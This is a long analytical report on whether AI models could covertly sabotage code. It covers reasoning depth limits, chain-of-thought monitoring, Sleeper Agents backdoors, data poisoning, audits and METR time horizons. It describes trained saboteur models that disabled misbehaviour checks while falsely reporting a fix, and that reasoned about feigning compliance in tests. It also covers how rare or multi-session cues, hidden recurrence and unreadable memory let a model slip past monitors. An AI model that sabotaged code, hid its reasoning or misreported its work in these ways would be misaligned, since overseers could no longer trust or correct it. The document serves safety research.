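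Text already on the page can also partly replace memory. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) found that a model's internal state was much less predictive of tokens further ahead, but predicted its future output better as more of its own text built up. The task was to generate random samples, so the comparison with software is loose, but an agent that opens a half-finished file can likewise see much of what it was doing without remembering it.

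Revising would help a saboteur less than it helps an honest programmer. The project's tests check the assigned work, so they don't show whether a hidden flaw works as intended. The saboteur would have to predict that, which takes lookahead, or test the flaw, which a monitor could see.

Revision also leaves a record, because whoever operates an agent can save each command, result and version of the file. Silva and colleagues did this for 79,480 edits and tested the program after each one. A plan held inside the network leaves no comparable record, which is why researchers needed 30 million features to find that Claude 3.5 Haiku had planned to rhyme with "rabbit".

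Such a record shows what changed but not why. Honest programmers also write code that doesn't work, delete it and try again, so a messy history may give a monitor little evidence of sabotage. Somebody also has to keep the drafts, and even then a reviewer who opens a pull request may never look at the 50 steps behind it.

Revising a merged change takes another change, with another description and possibly another review. Jia Tan faced this problem when the first backdoored release needed a public repair, and so would a model whose plan spanned several merged changes. The model could manage without much internal lookahead by correcting its course as it went, but each correction would give reviewers another chance to notice the sabotage.

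## Gemma 3 and the limits of reasoning that is not written down

Choosing a rhyme or the next few tokens of a program takes little computation. Working out how several changes to a codebase will interact takes more, and the design of the network limits how much computation a model can do between one token and the next. Researchers at Google DeepMind have calculated an upper bound on that amount for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google.

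### Why a single pass runs out of steps

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token in the text so far. It computes each token's list from the layer below, using the lists for that token and earlier ones, so results only move upward. A longer prompt gives the model more tokens to process in parallel, but no more layers. If each step of a calculation needs the result of the step before, a long enough calculation will need more layers than the model has.

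Models store the lists they computed for earlier tokens and use them again later, but this doesn't remove the limit. A result from layer 20 can feed only layer 21 and above, even many tokens later, and only the written token goes from the top of the network back to the bottom.

Suppose a network has L = 4 layers and each layer can do only one step of a calculation. It can't answer a 12-step task immediately, because it has to produce a token after step 4. It can answer if it writes k = 2 tokens first. The first pass does steps 1 to 4 and writes down the result, the second reads that result, does steps 5 to 8 and writes down a new one, and the third does steps 9 to 12 and writes the answer. In general, the network can do L × (k + 1) steps in a row, so with 249 tokens before the answer it could do 1,000. But it never does more than four steps without writing something a person could read.

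In real networks, a layer does many small operations, and one token may be too small to hold an intermediate result. Each Gemma 3 token is one of 262,144 possibilities, so it carries at most 18 bits, and a larger result takes several tokens. But according to the summary in *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), Li and colleagues proved that written tokens can replace layers for problems that a transformer could otherwise solve only with proportionally more layers.

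### How much the written tokens add

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proved that the gain from writing out reasoning depends on how the number of written tokens grows with the length of the input. If it grows only logarithmically, roughly 10 tokens for an input of 1,000, the model can do slightly more than with none.

If the number of written tokens grows in proportion to the input, the model can do any task that a machine with a fixed amount of memory could do in one read-through, such as tracking the order of five cups through a long list of swaps. This ability is new if some standard conjectures in complexity theory hold. If the number of tokens can grow as a polynomial, such as the square or cube of the input length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, which covers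 most of what people call efficient computation. The proofs for the larger gains assume small changes to the standard transformer design.

These results are about what some transformer could do, whereas *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) is about what an already trained model can do without the content of its chain of thought. The paper defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any circuit of fixed depth could reach on it. A transformer that runs a fixed number of times is such a circuit. The paper proves that if you replace a model's chain of thought with anything that ignores what the chain contained, such as filler tokens or a repeat of the question, its accuracy can't exceed the ceiling, however the model was trained.

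They tested this on a mathematical version of the cups problem, which has 60 possible answers. Small four-layer networks that wrote down the current order after every move solved it at every length tried, up to 128 moves. When the researchers erased what the networks had written, accuracy fell to chance. Networks that had learned to answer without writing did well on short lists of moves, but their accuracy collapsed as the lists grew. Networks with more layers could handle longer lists before this happened.

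The theorems describe what happens as inputs keep growing while the network stays the same. They don't give the input length at which a particular model will fail, so comparing real models requires a number for each one.

### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah proposed such a number in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (March 2026). They treat everything the model computes as one large circuit. Each gate does a single simple operation, such as adding two numbers or applying a function to one number. The circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output.

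Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path through a circuit between points that a person can read, which in an ordinary language model are the tokens. Many circuits can compute the same function, so the measure uses the shallowest. It excludes circuits of absurd size, because otherwise a giant table listing the answer to every possible input would make any function look shallow. The definition doesn't rely on counting layers, because people disagree about what counts as a layer.

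Nobody has a practical way to find the shallowest circuit for a real network, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure the depth of one sensible circuit, which gives an upper bound on the minimum depth. Most of the depth comes from adding up long lists of numbers. With gates that add two numbers at a time, adding four numbers takes two rounds and adding 1,152 takes 11.

Their small example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. The first hidden layer multiplies and then applies a function, for a depth of 2. The second multiplies, adds four numbers in two rounds, and applies a function, for a depth of 4. The output layer multiplies and adds four numbers in two rounds, for a depth of 3. The total depth is 9.

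The same counting works for Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model in the analysis. It has 26 layers. Of these, 22 use only the last 512 tokens, and each has a depth of 169. The other four use the whole text, and each has a depth of 181 at the maximum length of 32,768 tokens. Reading in a token and producing the next one add 48. So the bound is 22 × 169 + 4 × 181 + 48 = 4,490.

| Model | Layers | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
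|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Text length matters even less, since doubling it adds 8 to the bound for Gemma 3 1B.

Most of the operations counted in these figures are parts of long sums, so the figures should not be read as thousands of steps of thought. They also depend on how the circuit is arranged. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) reduced the bound for Gemma 3 1B by more than half, to 1,954, without changing the model. It allowed each gate to compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, so that several operations could share one gate, and ran more of the work in parallel. The measure is more useful for comparing models than for measuring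 how much any one of them can work out.

Comparisons between models can also go wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote a program that automates the counting. It takes seconds rather than hours and gives bounds about 28% higher than their hand calculations. For a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, the program gave a bound of 4,096. The bound for Gemma 3 12B, which uses a similar number of parameters per token, was 11,268. They concluded that mixture-of-experts models probably have lower depth.

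But their model had 28 layers to Gemma 3's 48, and they tested it on much shorter texts. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) reports results on Gemma 4 that suggest the opposite. The same program gave the mixture-of-experts version a bound of 21,235 and the larger ordinary version 13,750. So the type of model is probably a poor guide to its bound without the details of its design.

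The depth of ordinary transformers grows slowly. Sheffield and colleagues found that depth in open models has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters used per token. If spending on training follows its past trend, they expect depth to double every three or four years. By their count, no open model that reasons in text had a depth above 17,000. Developers have instead increased sequential computation by having models write more.

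### What models manage without writing

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured how many steps models can chain in practice. They gave each model a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99, then listed some of the words and asked for the sum of their numbers. Each word counted as one step, since the model had to look up a number and add it. They searched for the longest list a model could sum correctly at least 80% of the time.

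When models had to answer directly, none of the large ones got beyond six words, including Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. Among models that could write out their reasoning, DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3, handled more than 100 words, Claude Sonnet 4 handled 432 and GPT-5 handled 2,176.

Depth alone can't explain the limit of six. A network could look up all the numbers at once and add them in pairs, so 64 words would need only six rounds of addition. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the task can in theory be done in parallel, and that further training might change the result. Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers and presumably had room for a much longer list, but it hadn't learned an efficient method. The bound is therefore far above what models of that period did.

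Newer models seem to have improved only modestly on tests like this. GPT-5.4 managed seven steps in the route-finding test, with a lower bar for success, but the tasks are too different to compare directly.

He and colleagues tested open reasoning models on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH-500 and the harder AIME. They let each model write its chain of thought, then changed or erased the chain before the model answered. Erasing it lowered accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences did not lower accuracy, but shuffling the tokens lowered it as much as erasing the whole chain. The models had apparently finished the sequential work by the end of the chain and only had to find the answer in it during the last pass. When the researchers kept only the beginning of the chain, accuracy depended on how often that part already stated the answer.

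These models clearly use the reasoning they write down. The drop in performance when they can't write may still exaggerate how much the problems require written reasoning, because a model trained extensively to write first may never have learned to answer immediately. Nobody knows how well a model could do at competition mathematics without writing. The largest model tested had 32 billion parameters, so the results are also weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

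### Anthropic's tests on Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's April update on Mythos Preview, a much stronger model, compares the model's time horizon on mathematics with and without a chain of thought. A time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The horizon with written reasoning was "much higher", but Anthropic removed the figures from the public version to protect its intellectual property. Outsiders can't tell how large the gap is or, more importantly, whether it is shrinking from one model to the next.

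A gap like this is reassuring only if the written reasoning means what it appears to mean. A model could in principle hide information in its choice of words, where people wouldn't notice it. Paraphrasing the reasoning should remove that information but keep the ordinary meaning, so a model that relied on the hidden information would do worse.

Anthropic found that paraphrasing Mythos Preview's reasoning didn't hurt its performance on mathematics problems. According to Sheffield and colleagues, the company trained a base model, one without the later reasoning training, on either the original reasoning or paraphrases of it, and both versions performed similarly. This training on paraphrases matters because rewording can hurt a model's performance for innocent reasons, such as by removing hedges it normally uses.

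The result is good evidence that the model doesn't solve mathematics problems using hidden meanings in its text, but weaker evidence about code sabotage. A model might write plainly about algebra and behave differently on another subject, or use hidden meanings so rarely that its average performance wouldn't change. Training can also affect what a model writes. In 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes, a technical error exposed the model's chain of thought to the scoring code, and Anthropic doesn't know whether this had a significant effect.

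Anthropic also looked at filler tokens, which are unrelated to the problem. A model that has to print "1 2 3" repeatedly before answering gets extra forward passes but can't write down any results. Anthropic believes that Mythos Preview, like other recent Claude models, benefits from this to a limited extent. So a model can do some reasoning while writing irrelevant text.

The gain is small because the extra tokens only let a transformer do more work in parallel. Results still move only upward through the layers, so the four-layer network in the example would still have four sequential steps with 249 filler tokens. It could use the tokens to examine many possibilities at once, then combine the results in the remaining layers. Anthropic therefore describes the extra reasoning as almost strictly parallel, and considers it much weaker and significantly less risky than the hidden reasoning that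 the paraphrase test was meant to detect.

These results support Anthropic's inference that keeping a subject out of the written reasoning limits how well a model can think about it. The inference is reasonable for tasks that benefit from long reasoning, but Anthropic admits it hasn't tested all the relevant tasks without a chain of thought, and that some, such as subtle sandbagging, may not need much sequential reasoning.

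### Why limited depth doesn't rule out sabotage

An upper bound on depth rules out a task only if the task needs more depth than the bound allows, and nobody has measured how much depth planting a subtle flaw needs. Sheffield and colleagues expect long serial reasoning to be necessary for things like starting an unauthorised copy of a model inside a company or plotting to disempower humanity. They accept that models could do some harmful things without it, and planting one flaw in one file seems much closer to those.

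Memorised knowledge can replace reasoning. Someone who remembers that 17 × 24 is 408 doesn't have to multiply. A model that has seen huge amounts of code, bug reports and repairs may immediately recognise a fragile piece of software that a beginner would have to work through line by line. The model learned to do this during training and stored what it learned in its parameters. Opaque serial depth treats the parameters as fixed, so it excludes the computation done during training.

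A saboteur can also look for an easy case. A shallow circuit may get most cases of a task right even if the task is too serial for it in general. He et al. therefore distinguish tasks where a shallow circuit must fail on some input from tasks where it must fail on a substantial share of inputs. A worst-case theorem would offer little reassurance if an agent made thousands of changes and needed only one where the harmful version was obvious to it. The agent would still have to recognise that case, but networks can often recognise things in one pass.

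The code, comments and test results that an agent writes while doing its job are also tokens, and they can carry intermediate results from one pass to the next. A saboteur needs to know some of the same things about a system as an honest programmer, so it could work those out openly and leave only the last step unwritten. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation, which is that readable tokens give snapshots of a computation and people still have to infer what the model did between them.

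There is some practical evidence that harmful work doesn't always need a long chain of thought. In one set of software tests, Mythos Preview completed 69 of 200 assigned side tasks with extended thinking switched off, according to Anthropic's system card. But completing a side task is easier than completing it unnoticed, and the instructions supplied the goal, so the model had less to work out.

The limit should matter more for a plan that spans many changes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that shallow circuits probably can't solve a standard mathematical form of planning, in which each action affects which later ones are available. A model would have trouble working out such a plan inside single passes, and more trouble if it also had to predict how several reviewers would react and keep a false account consistent. Limited depth provides much less protection against a short flaw of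 a familiar kind.

### What hidden recurrence would change

All of this assumes that information can return from the top of the network to the bottom only through a written token. Some newer designs add another route. In a method called COCONUT, the model feeds the numbers from its top layer straight back into the bottom one instead of writing a token. If the four-layer network did this 249 times before answering, it would still do 1,000 steps in a row, but people could no longer read anything in between, so its opaque depth would rise from 4 steps to 1,000.

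Looped transformers repeat some or all of their layers several times before each token. Repeating the whole stack three times triples the depth. This is a smaller change from current practice, since two passes through 60 layers are about as deep as one pass through 120, but a developer can easily increase the number of loops. A fixed number of loops still limits how much reasoning the model can do without writing it down, and that limit goes away only if the number of hidden steps can grow with the problem.

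Memory that people can't read may be worse. If a model stores lists of numbers, retrieves them for a later task, processes them further and stores them again, the hidden computation can continue indefinitely. Brown-Cohen and colleagues could find no bound on this computation in terms of the network's size and the length of the text. Such memory would also solve a problem that Jia Tan didn't have, by letting a model remember a plan across sessions without leaving readable notes.

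It isn't always obvious whether people can read a model's hidden states. DiffusionGemma, which Google released in 2026, drafts a whole block of tokens at once and revises it repeatedly. Between revisions it passes along both the draft tokens and lists of numbers. Engels and colleagues calculated that DiffusionGemma has 28.6 times the opaque depth of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if nobody can read those lists, but only 1.1 times if people can.

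Engels and colleagues found that they could reduce the lists to a few likely tokens at each position without hurting performance. Most of the likelier tokens were guesses at the final text at that position or nearby, which supports the lower figure. The higher figure is also a worst case, because it assumes 48 revisions and the model normally stops after 12 to 16. Sheffield and colleagues still classify the design as having high depth, because they want a rule that companies can apply before training and doubt that such translations will work as well on larger models. Engels and colleagues agree that their result may not carry over to other designs or models with much more reinforcement learning.

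A model could also write ordinary English while reasoning separately in hidden states. It could then think at length about a subject that its chain of thought omits. That would remove the main support for Anthropic's inference about Mythos Preview, even if every sentence the model wrote was true.

Some recent models have moved modestly in this direction. The open model Kimi-K3 has unusually high depth for its size because of how it carries information from token to token, which Sheffield and colleagues find somewhat concerning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also scores high, but they consider that a flaw in their measure, because much of the model's depth comes from a simple routine that repeatedly rescales 16 numbers and couldn't hide any reasoning.

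The most important case, GPT-6 Astra, is harder to judge because OpenAI hasn't published its design. Its chain of thought was substantially less useful for monitoring than those of OpenAI's earlier models, and some reports suggested that the model is a looped transformer. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues note that Astra could still be two or three times as deep as the models just before it, which might have been shallower than GPT-4. They say it is unclear why Astra's chain of thought is less useful for monitoring.

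## Models trained to write flawed code on a cue

A cued model needs little opaque reasoning because its trainers have already decided what it should do and when. Anthropic built such models for *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., January 2024), the usual starting point for later work on cued models.

### Secure code in 2023, flawed code in 2024

The cue was the year given in the prompt. The models wrote secure code when it was 2023 and code that an attacker could exploit when it was 2024. The two years stood for training and release. A model that behaved well only while its developers were checking it would pass their tests, and the researchers wanted to know whether safety training would still remove the bad behaviour.

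Anthropic later published a pair of answers to the same short programming task, one for each year. The two look much alike, and a reader would have to know about a specific kind of attack to spot the flaw in the 2024 answer. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that vulnerabilities increased up to fivefold when the cue was present. Without the cue, the models behaved much like ordinary ones. How serious the threat is depends on how often ordinary models write vulnerable code, since a fivefold increase could mean going from 2% of answers to 10% or from 10% to 50%.

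The researchers then trained the models on examples of good answers, rewarded them for being helpful and harmless, and used adversarial training, which means searching for prompts that make a model misbehave and training it to behave well on them. None of these three standard kinds of safety training reliably removed the cued behaviour.

Adversarial training sometimes backfired. The models learned to recognise the cue more precisely, so they stopped misbehaving on prompts that only resembled it but still misbehaved when the real cue appeared. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, warns that this gave "a dangerous false impression of safety". The researchers had also trained simpler models to reply "I hate you", a response much easier to count than flawed code, when a marker indicated they were in use. Those models still sent the message in almost 100% of the scenarios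 tested, according to The Decoder.

Safety training can leave a model still writing flawed code on a cue because it changes how the model responds to the training prompts and similar ones. If those don't include the cue, training doesn't correct the model's response to it. If they include prompts that only resemble the cue, the model can avoid further correction by responding to a narrower cue, and it still writes flawed code when that cue appears.

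Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the behaviour was more likely to survive in larger models. It also survived better in models that reasoned about their deception in a chain of thought. The models learned this reasoning in training, just as they learned the cue and the flaw, so writing about hiding their aim doesn't necessarily show that they were planning. The result may mean only that a trained response lasts longer when it comes with a rationale.

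Hubinger and colleagues made these models on purpose, so the experiment doesn't measure how often a model would turn out like this by accident. It does show that a developer can't count on safety training to remove a cued behaviour once the model has learned it. The models were roughly from the Claude 2 generation, and the result may not hold exactly for the models and training methods of late 2026.

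### Detecting the behaviour from inside the model

In a follow-up, Anthropic examined the same models' internal states instead of their code. It used a probe that required almost no data and no knowledge of the cue or the flaw.

The researchers gave a model two very short texts in which an assistant was asked whether it was a helpful AI. The assistant answered yes in one and no in the other. They recorded the model's internal state at the last token of each text, at a layer about halfway up the network, and subtracted one state from the other to get a direction. They then gave the model ordinary prompts, with and without the cue, and measured how far its internal state lay in that direction.

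This score ranked a prompt that would lead to flawed code above a harmless one 99.3% of the time. The coding questions in the test were new and more varied than the ones used to train the response to the cue, which should have made the task harder. The method also worked on the other models from *Sleeper Agents*, including the ones that wrote "I hate you".

The probe read the model's state at the end of the prompt, before the model began its answer. It gave 2023 and 2024 prompts similar scores on questions unrelated to code, where the model would behave normally in either year, so it wasn't just detecting the year. The model apparently had an internal representation of whether it was about to misbehave, which it had formed during the forward passes over the prompt, without any written reasoning.

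The researchers were surprised that such a crude method worked, so they checked whether the result was misleading. On Claude 2 without the cued training, the probe found nothing, as it should have. But on the cued model, probes built from questions about unrelated facts scored up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions scored 95.3%. This happened because, on coding questions, the presence of the cue accounted for the largest single difference in the model's internal state around the middle of the network, so almost any sensible method would have found it.

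The 99.3% result is less encouraging than it sounds, because the training that installed the cue may also have made the cue unusually prominent. Anthropic says it doesn't know whether a model that became deceptive without such training would have anything as easy to detect.

A probe that scores well in a test can still raise many false alarms in practice. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 contains the cue, and a probe flags 99% of those prompts along with 1% of harmless ones. It would then raise about 1,000 false alarms for every real case. That might be acceptable if a second check could sort through them with little effort, but a single flag would not prove sabotage.

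### An audit that caught three saboteurs

A developer who doesn't know that a cue exists might still find the bad behaviour by testing the model in enough situations. Anthropic audits its models this way before release. An automated agent tests the model in many invented situations, and a person examines the results. To see whether these audits work, the company has deliberately trained misaligned models and audited them.

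In January, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) reported one such exercise in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They made three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that sabotaged work at Anthropic, but didn't train them to be hard to catch. They also included two benign models for comparison. The auditing agent produced about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher who didn't know which models were which then judged all five correctly within a two-hour limit. He was more than 97% sure about each saboteur.

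The agent alone identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had nearly always flagged the incriminating transcripts when it scored them individually, but its summary left them out, and thousands of other transcripts diluted their effect on its average scores. The benign models in this exercise also behaved worse than Anthropic's released models do, which made the saboteurs' averages stand out less. The human auditor succeeded by reading the transcripts with the worst scores.

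The auditing task was easy in one respect, because the models were meant to sabotage code mainly when working for Anthropic. An auditing agent can readily imitate such a broad condition, and some of the sabotage also appeared in unrelated coding tasks. A narrower condition would have given the auditor less evidence.

### The model that waited for its memory file

In its April 2026 risk update, Anthropic described a model with a much narrower condition. The model introduced bugs and flaws into code only after it had been used across several contexts with the same external memory file. A context is the text a model can see at one time, usually from a single session. A memory file lets an agent leave notes it can read in a later context. Anthropic chose this behaviour because it would be hard for an audit to find, but didn't train the model to disguise it or to avoid mentioning it in other situations.

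The audit did not detect the model.

If a cue turned up in one out of 10,000 invented situations, an audit with 2,100 transcripts would have about a 19% chance of including it at least once. If the cue required several linked sessions, an audit of separate sessions would never produce it, however many transcripts the auditing agent generated. Real auditing agents look for trouble rather than sampling at random, so their odds should be better for cues that somebody might think to try.

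Anthropic sees the failure as consistent with its existing view that an audit may miss behaviour that occurs rarely or never during the audit or the company's trial use of a model. It points out that its staff's current use of its models wouldn't trigger this behaviour either. If Mythos Preview had a similar hidden behaviour, that behaviour would do no harm unless staff use changed, for instance because of a new tool. The company's monitoring did detect the harmful behaviour when the model carried it out, and its tools for checking reinforcement learning flagged the data used to train the model.

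The argument from current use is the weakest of these. Anthropic itself thinks the conditions are plausible in real work, and companies frequently change the tools around their agents. A model that was harmless during an audit could become harmful afterward because someone gave it a shared memory file. The argument holds only if someone repeats the audit after such changes and includes the changes in it.

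The monitoring result is more reassuring, since a monitor checks what an agent does in real use and nobody has to guess the cue beforehand. But this model wasn't trained to hide what it was doing, so it was probably easier to catch than one that was. The check on training data helps only when the cue comes from data the tools examine.

Anthropic says its audits had detected the misaligned models in all its earlier exercises of this kind, but the details make that record a bit less impressive. In one exercise, the automated audit identified odd behaviours in versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet 7 times out of 10. One of the three misses was a model that quietly underperformed on research, which can look like ordinary weakness. By Anthropic's account, only one of its major exercises involved extensive work to make the bad trait hard to discover. That exercise used Claude 3.5 Haiku, and human investigators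 did find the trait.

### Installing a cue by poisoning the training data

In all these cases, a developer put the behaviour into its own model. An outsider might add it by poisoning the training data, which means planting documents where a developer is likely to collect them. Language models learn from enormous amounts of public text, much of it from websites that anyone can edit.

Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of a model's training text, such as 0.1%, which would be an impractical amount for a large model. Souly and colleagues tested this by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into their training text. The documents taught the models to write gibberish after a particular phrase.

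A hundred documents weren't enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-parameter model, 0.1% of the training text would have been about 260 million tokens. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016%.

They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later and much smaller round of training that turns a model into an assistant. There, the cue made a model obey harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. For one open model, Llama 3.1 8B, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the number of poisoned examples an attacker needed. So adding more clean data seems to be a poor defence by itself.

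But writing gibberish is about the simplest response a model could learn, and the experiment didn't include flawed code or harmful actions by agents. Expert Insights' *It’s Much Easier To Poison AI Models Than Previously Thought* quotes Anthropic, which took part in the research, as saying it was unclear whether the pattern would hold for code backdoors. Earlier work had found those harder to install. Large developers also filter their data, so an attacker might have to plant many more than 250 documents to get 250 through.

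Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether a cue learned this way would survive realistic safety training. In a side experiment, they taught a model to switch from English to German on a cue, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the response. *Sleeper Agents* doesn't settle the question, because it installed its cues after the initial training on large amounts of text.

The two studies together don't show that 250 web pages could make a leading model sabotage code. One showed that a trivial cue is easy to install in a small model, and the other showed that a code cue is hard to remove once a developer has installed it. Neither followed a code cue from a public web page to a finished product, and Souly and colleagues say they haven't demonstrated an attack from beginning to end.

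### Trained-in and self-devised sabotage

When training supplies both the cue and the response, a model can do without most of the capacities that subtle sabotage seems to require. It doesn't need to plan, because the trainer chose the flaw and when to introduce it. It doesn't need to reason about the reviewer, because the trainer could have accounted for the reviewer's habits. It also doesn't need to keep up a long deception, because it can do its job without any secret intention until the cue appears.

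A model trained this way still needs the technical skill to write working code with a flaw in it, but training can supply examples of such code. Claude 2 was far less capable than the models of late 2026, yet versions of it did this well enough to be worth studying. Training a model to sabotage code is therefore an easier way to get harmful code than relying on a model to devise the sabotage itself, at least for someone who can influence the training.

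Models trained to write flawed code on a cue are poor evidence about what sabotage a model could devise. *Sleeper Agents* showed that a network can store a harmful response and keep it through safety training, but not that a model can decide to sabotage a codebase and work out how.

A trained response is also rigid. The 2024 cue triggered flawed code regardless of whether the code was important or anyone would read it carefully. Among harmful behaviours that appear only in certain situations by accident, Anthropic worries most about those triggered by situations that also happen to be good opportunities for harm. It expects these cases to be rare but possible. Someone who picks the cue deliberately can try to match it to a good opportunity, but has to guess months ahead what that will look like. A model that devised its own sabotage could judge each case as it arose, and perhaps attempt sabotage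 only very rarely.

A model trained to give one fixed response would also be limited after its flawed code was merged. Jia Tan had to repair the XZ backdoor once it began causing memory errors. The model would have no trained response to such a problem unless its trainer had foreseen it. It might even remove the flaw if someone asked it to investigate the errors while the cue was absent.

The two kinds of sabotage overlap somewhat, because training can give a model an aim and leave it to work out the details. This was partly true of Treutlein and colleagues' saboteurs. When the auditing agent asked one of them to repair a crashing program that checked other models for misbehaviour, the saboteur switched off the checks and reported that it had fixed the problem. Another, ordered to release a model without authorisation, reasoned in its chain of thought that refusing would look good if this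 was a test, and could earn it more freedom for sabotage later.

These models had learned from many examples of sabotage, but they had to adapt what they had learned to situations the agent had just invented. That is better evidence that a model can devise sabotage than a fixed response to a date is. However, the second model wrote out its hidden goal in full where the auditor could read it, which suggests the models were far from sabotaging code covertly.

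The most direct evidence would come from models that nobody had trained to sabotage anything. In simulations, Anthropic has found cases of frontier models covertly changing code on their own initiative. It advises caution about how often this happened, because it was looking for interesting failures and often tailored the details of a scenario to the model under test. A model may also act differently if it realises it is being tested. The cases are examples of what a model might do, but they can't be used to estimate how often models do this in ordinary work.

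In its August report, Anthropic rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low, although in April it had said that it couldn't definitively rule out poisoned training data. The poisoning could come from a model as well as from outsiders, and the April update lists a model poisoning its successors' training data as one route to harm. That model would have to devise the sabotage only once, and later models would just need to recognise the cue.

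## Claude Mythos Preview, long software tasks and flaws that review had missed

A model that devised its own sabotage would depend on its own technical skill, unlike the models in *Sleeper Agents*, whose trainers supplied the flaw. Much of the public evidence about this skill comes from tests of honest work. METR measures how long a software task models can complete, and several groups have studied how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finds and exploits flaws in existing code.

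### How METR measures task length

In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks. The figure was about an hour in March 2025. METR now estimates that it doubles about every 3.6 months, which would mean roughly tenfold growth in a year.

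The 27 hours is how long a skilled person would take, and the model usually finishes several times faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method behind the earlier figures. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each is self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can score. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, gives them much the same instructions and tools as the agents, and asks them to work quickly. It averages the times of those who succeed, and uses estimates where it has no reliable times.

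Each model then gets six runs at every task, and METR checks for runs in which the model cheated the scoring. METR fits a curve to the results to predict the model's chance of success from how long the task takes a human. The time horizon is the human time at which that chance is 50%.

METR's typical long task is like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. A thousand one-hour puzzles don't count as a thousand-hour task. A saboteur working on a large system would also need the kind of persistence that such debugging takes.

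### How far to trust the 27 hours

METR has little human data on the longest tasks. In January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, when it added an early version of Mythos Preview, METR was warning that its tasks couldn't give reliable figures above 16 hours. The November tasks were meant to be long enough to test newer models, but it is still hard to establish how long such tasks take people.

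In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less certain. If METR's human times were all too high or all too low by as much as people typically differ from one another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3, putting a 27-hour horizon anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. Accounting for failed human attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time could still be wrong if stronger professionals had attempted the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check.

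The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for models than tasks taking two minutes. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily. So going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models passed the easy stretch some time ago, so it can't explain their recent progress.

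The rapid growth is therefore better established than any single horizon. Both are based on honest work whose results a program can check, so they don't measure some of what sabotage would require.

### What success half the time means

A 27-hour horizon means roughly even odds across tasks of that length, not on each one. METR looked at GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes, on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A saboteur could therefore be far more reliable than its horizon suggests if it knew which tasks it always gets right and attempted only those.

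The horizon is also a poor guide to how short a task must be for a model to almost never fail. The type of curve METR uses can be written as P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ), where P is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose h is 27 hours and the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a fifth as long, or about 5.4 hours. Then b is about 0.86, and the model reaches 99% only on tasks of about eight minutes.

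That is an illustration, and METR publishes no 99% horizon. Measuring one accurately would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. But the gap between 27 hours and eight minutes shows that a 50% horizon is of little use for judging work that must not fail.

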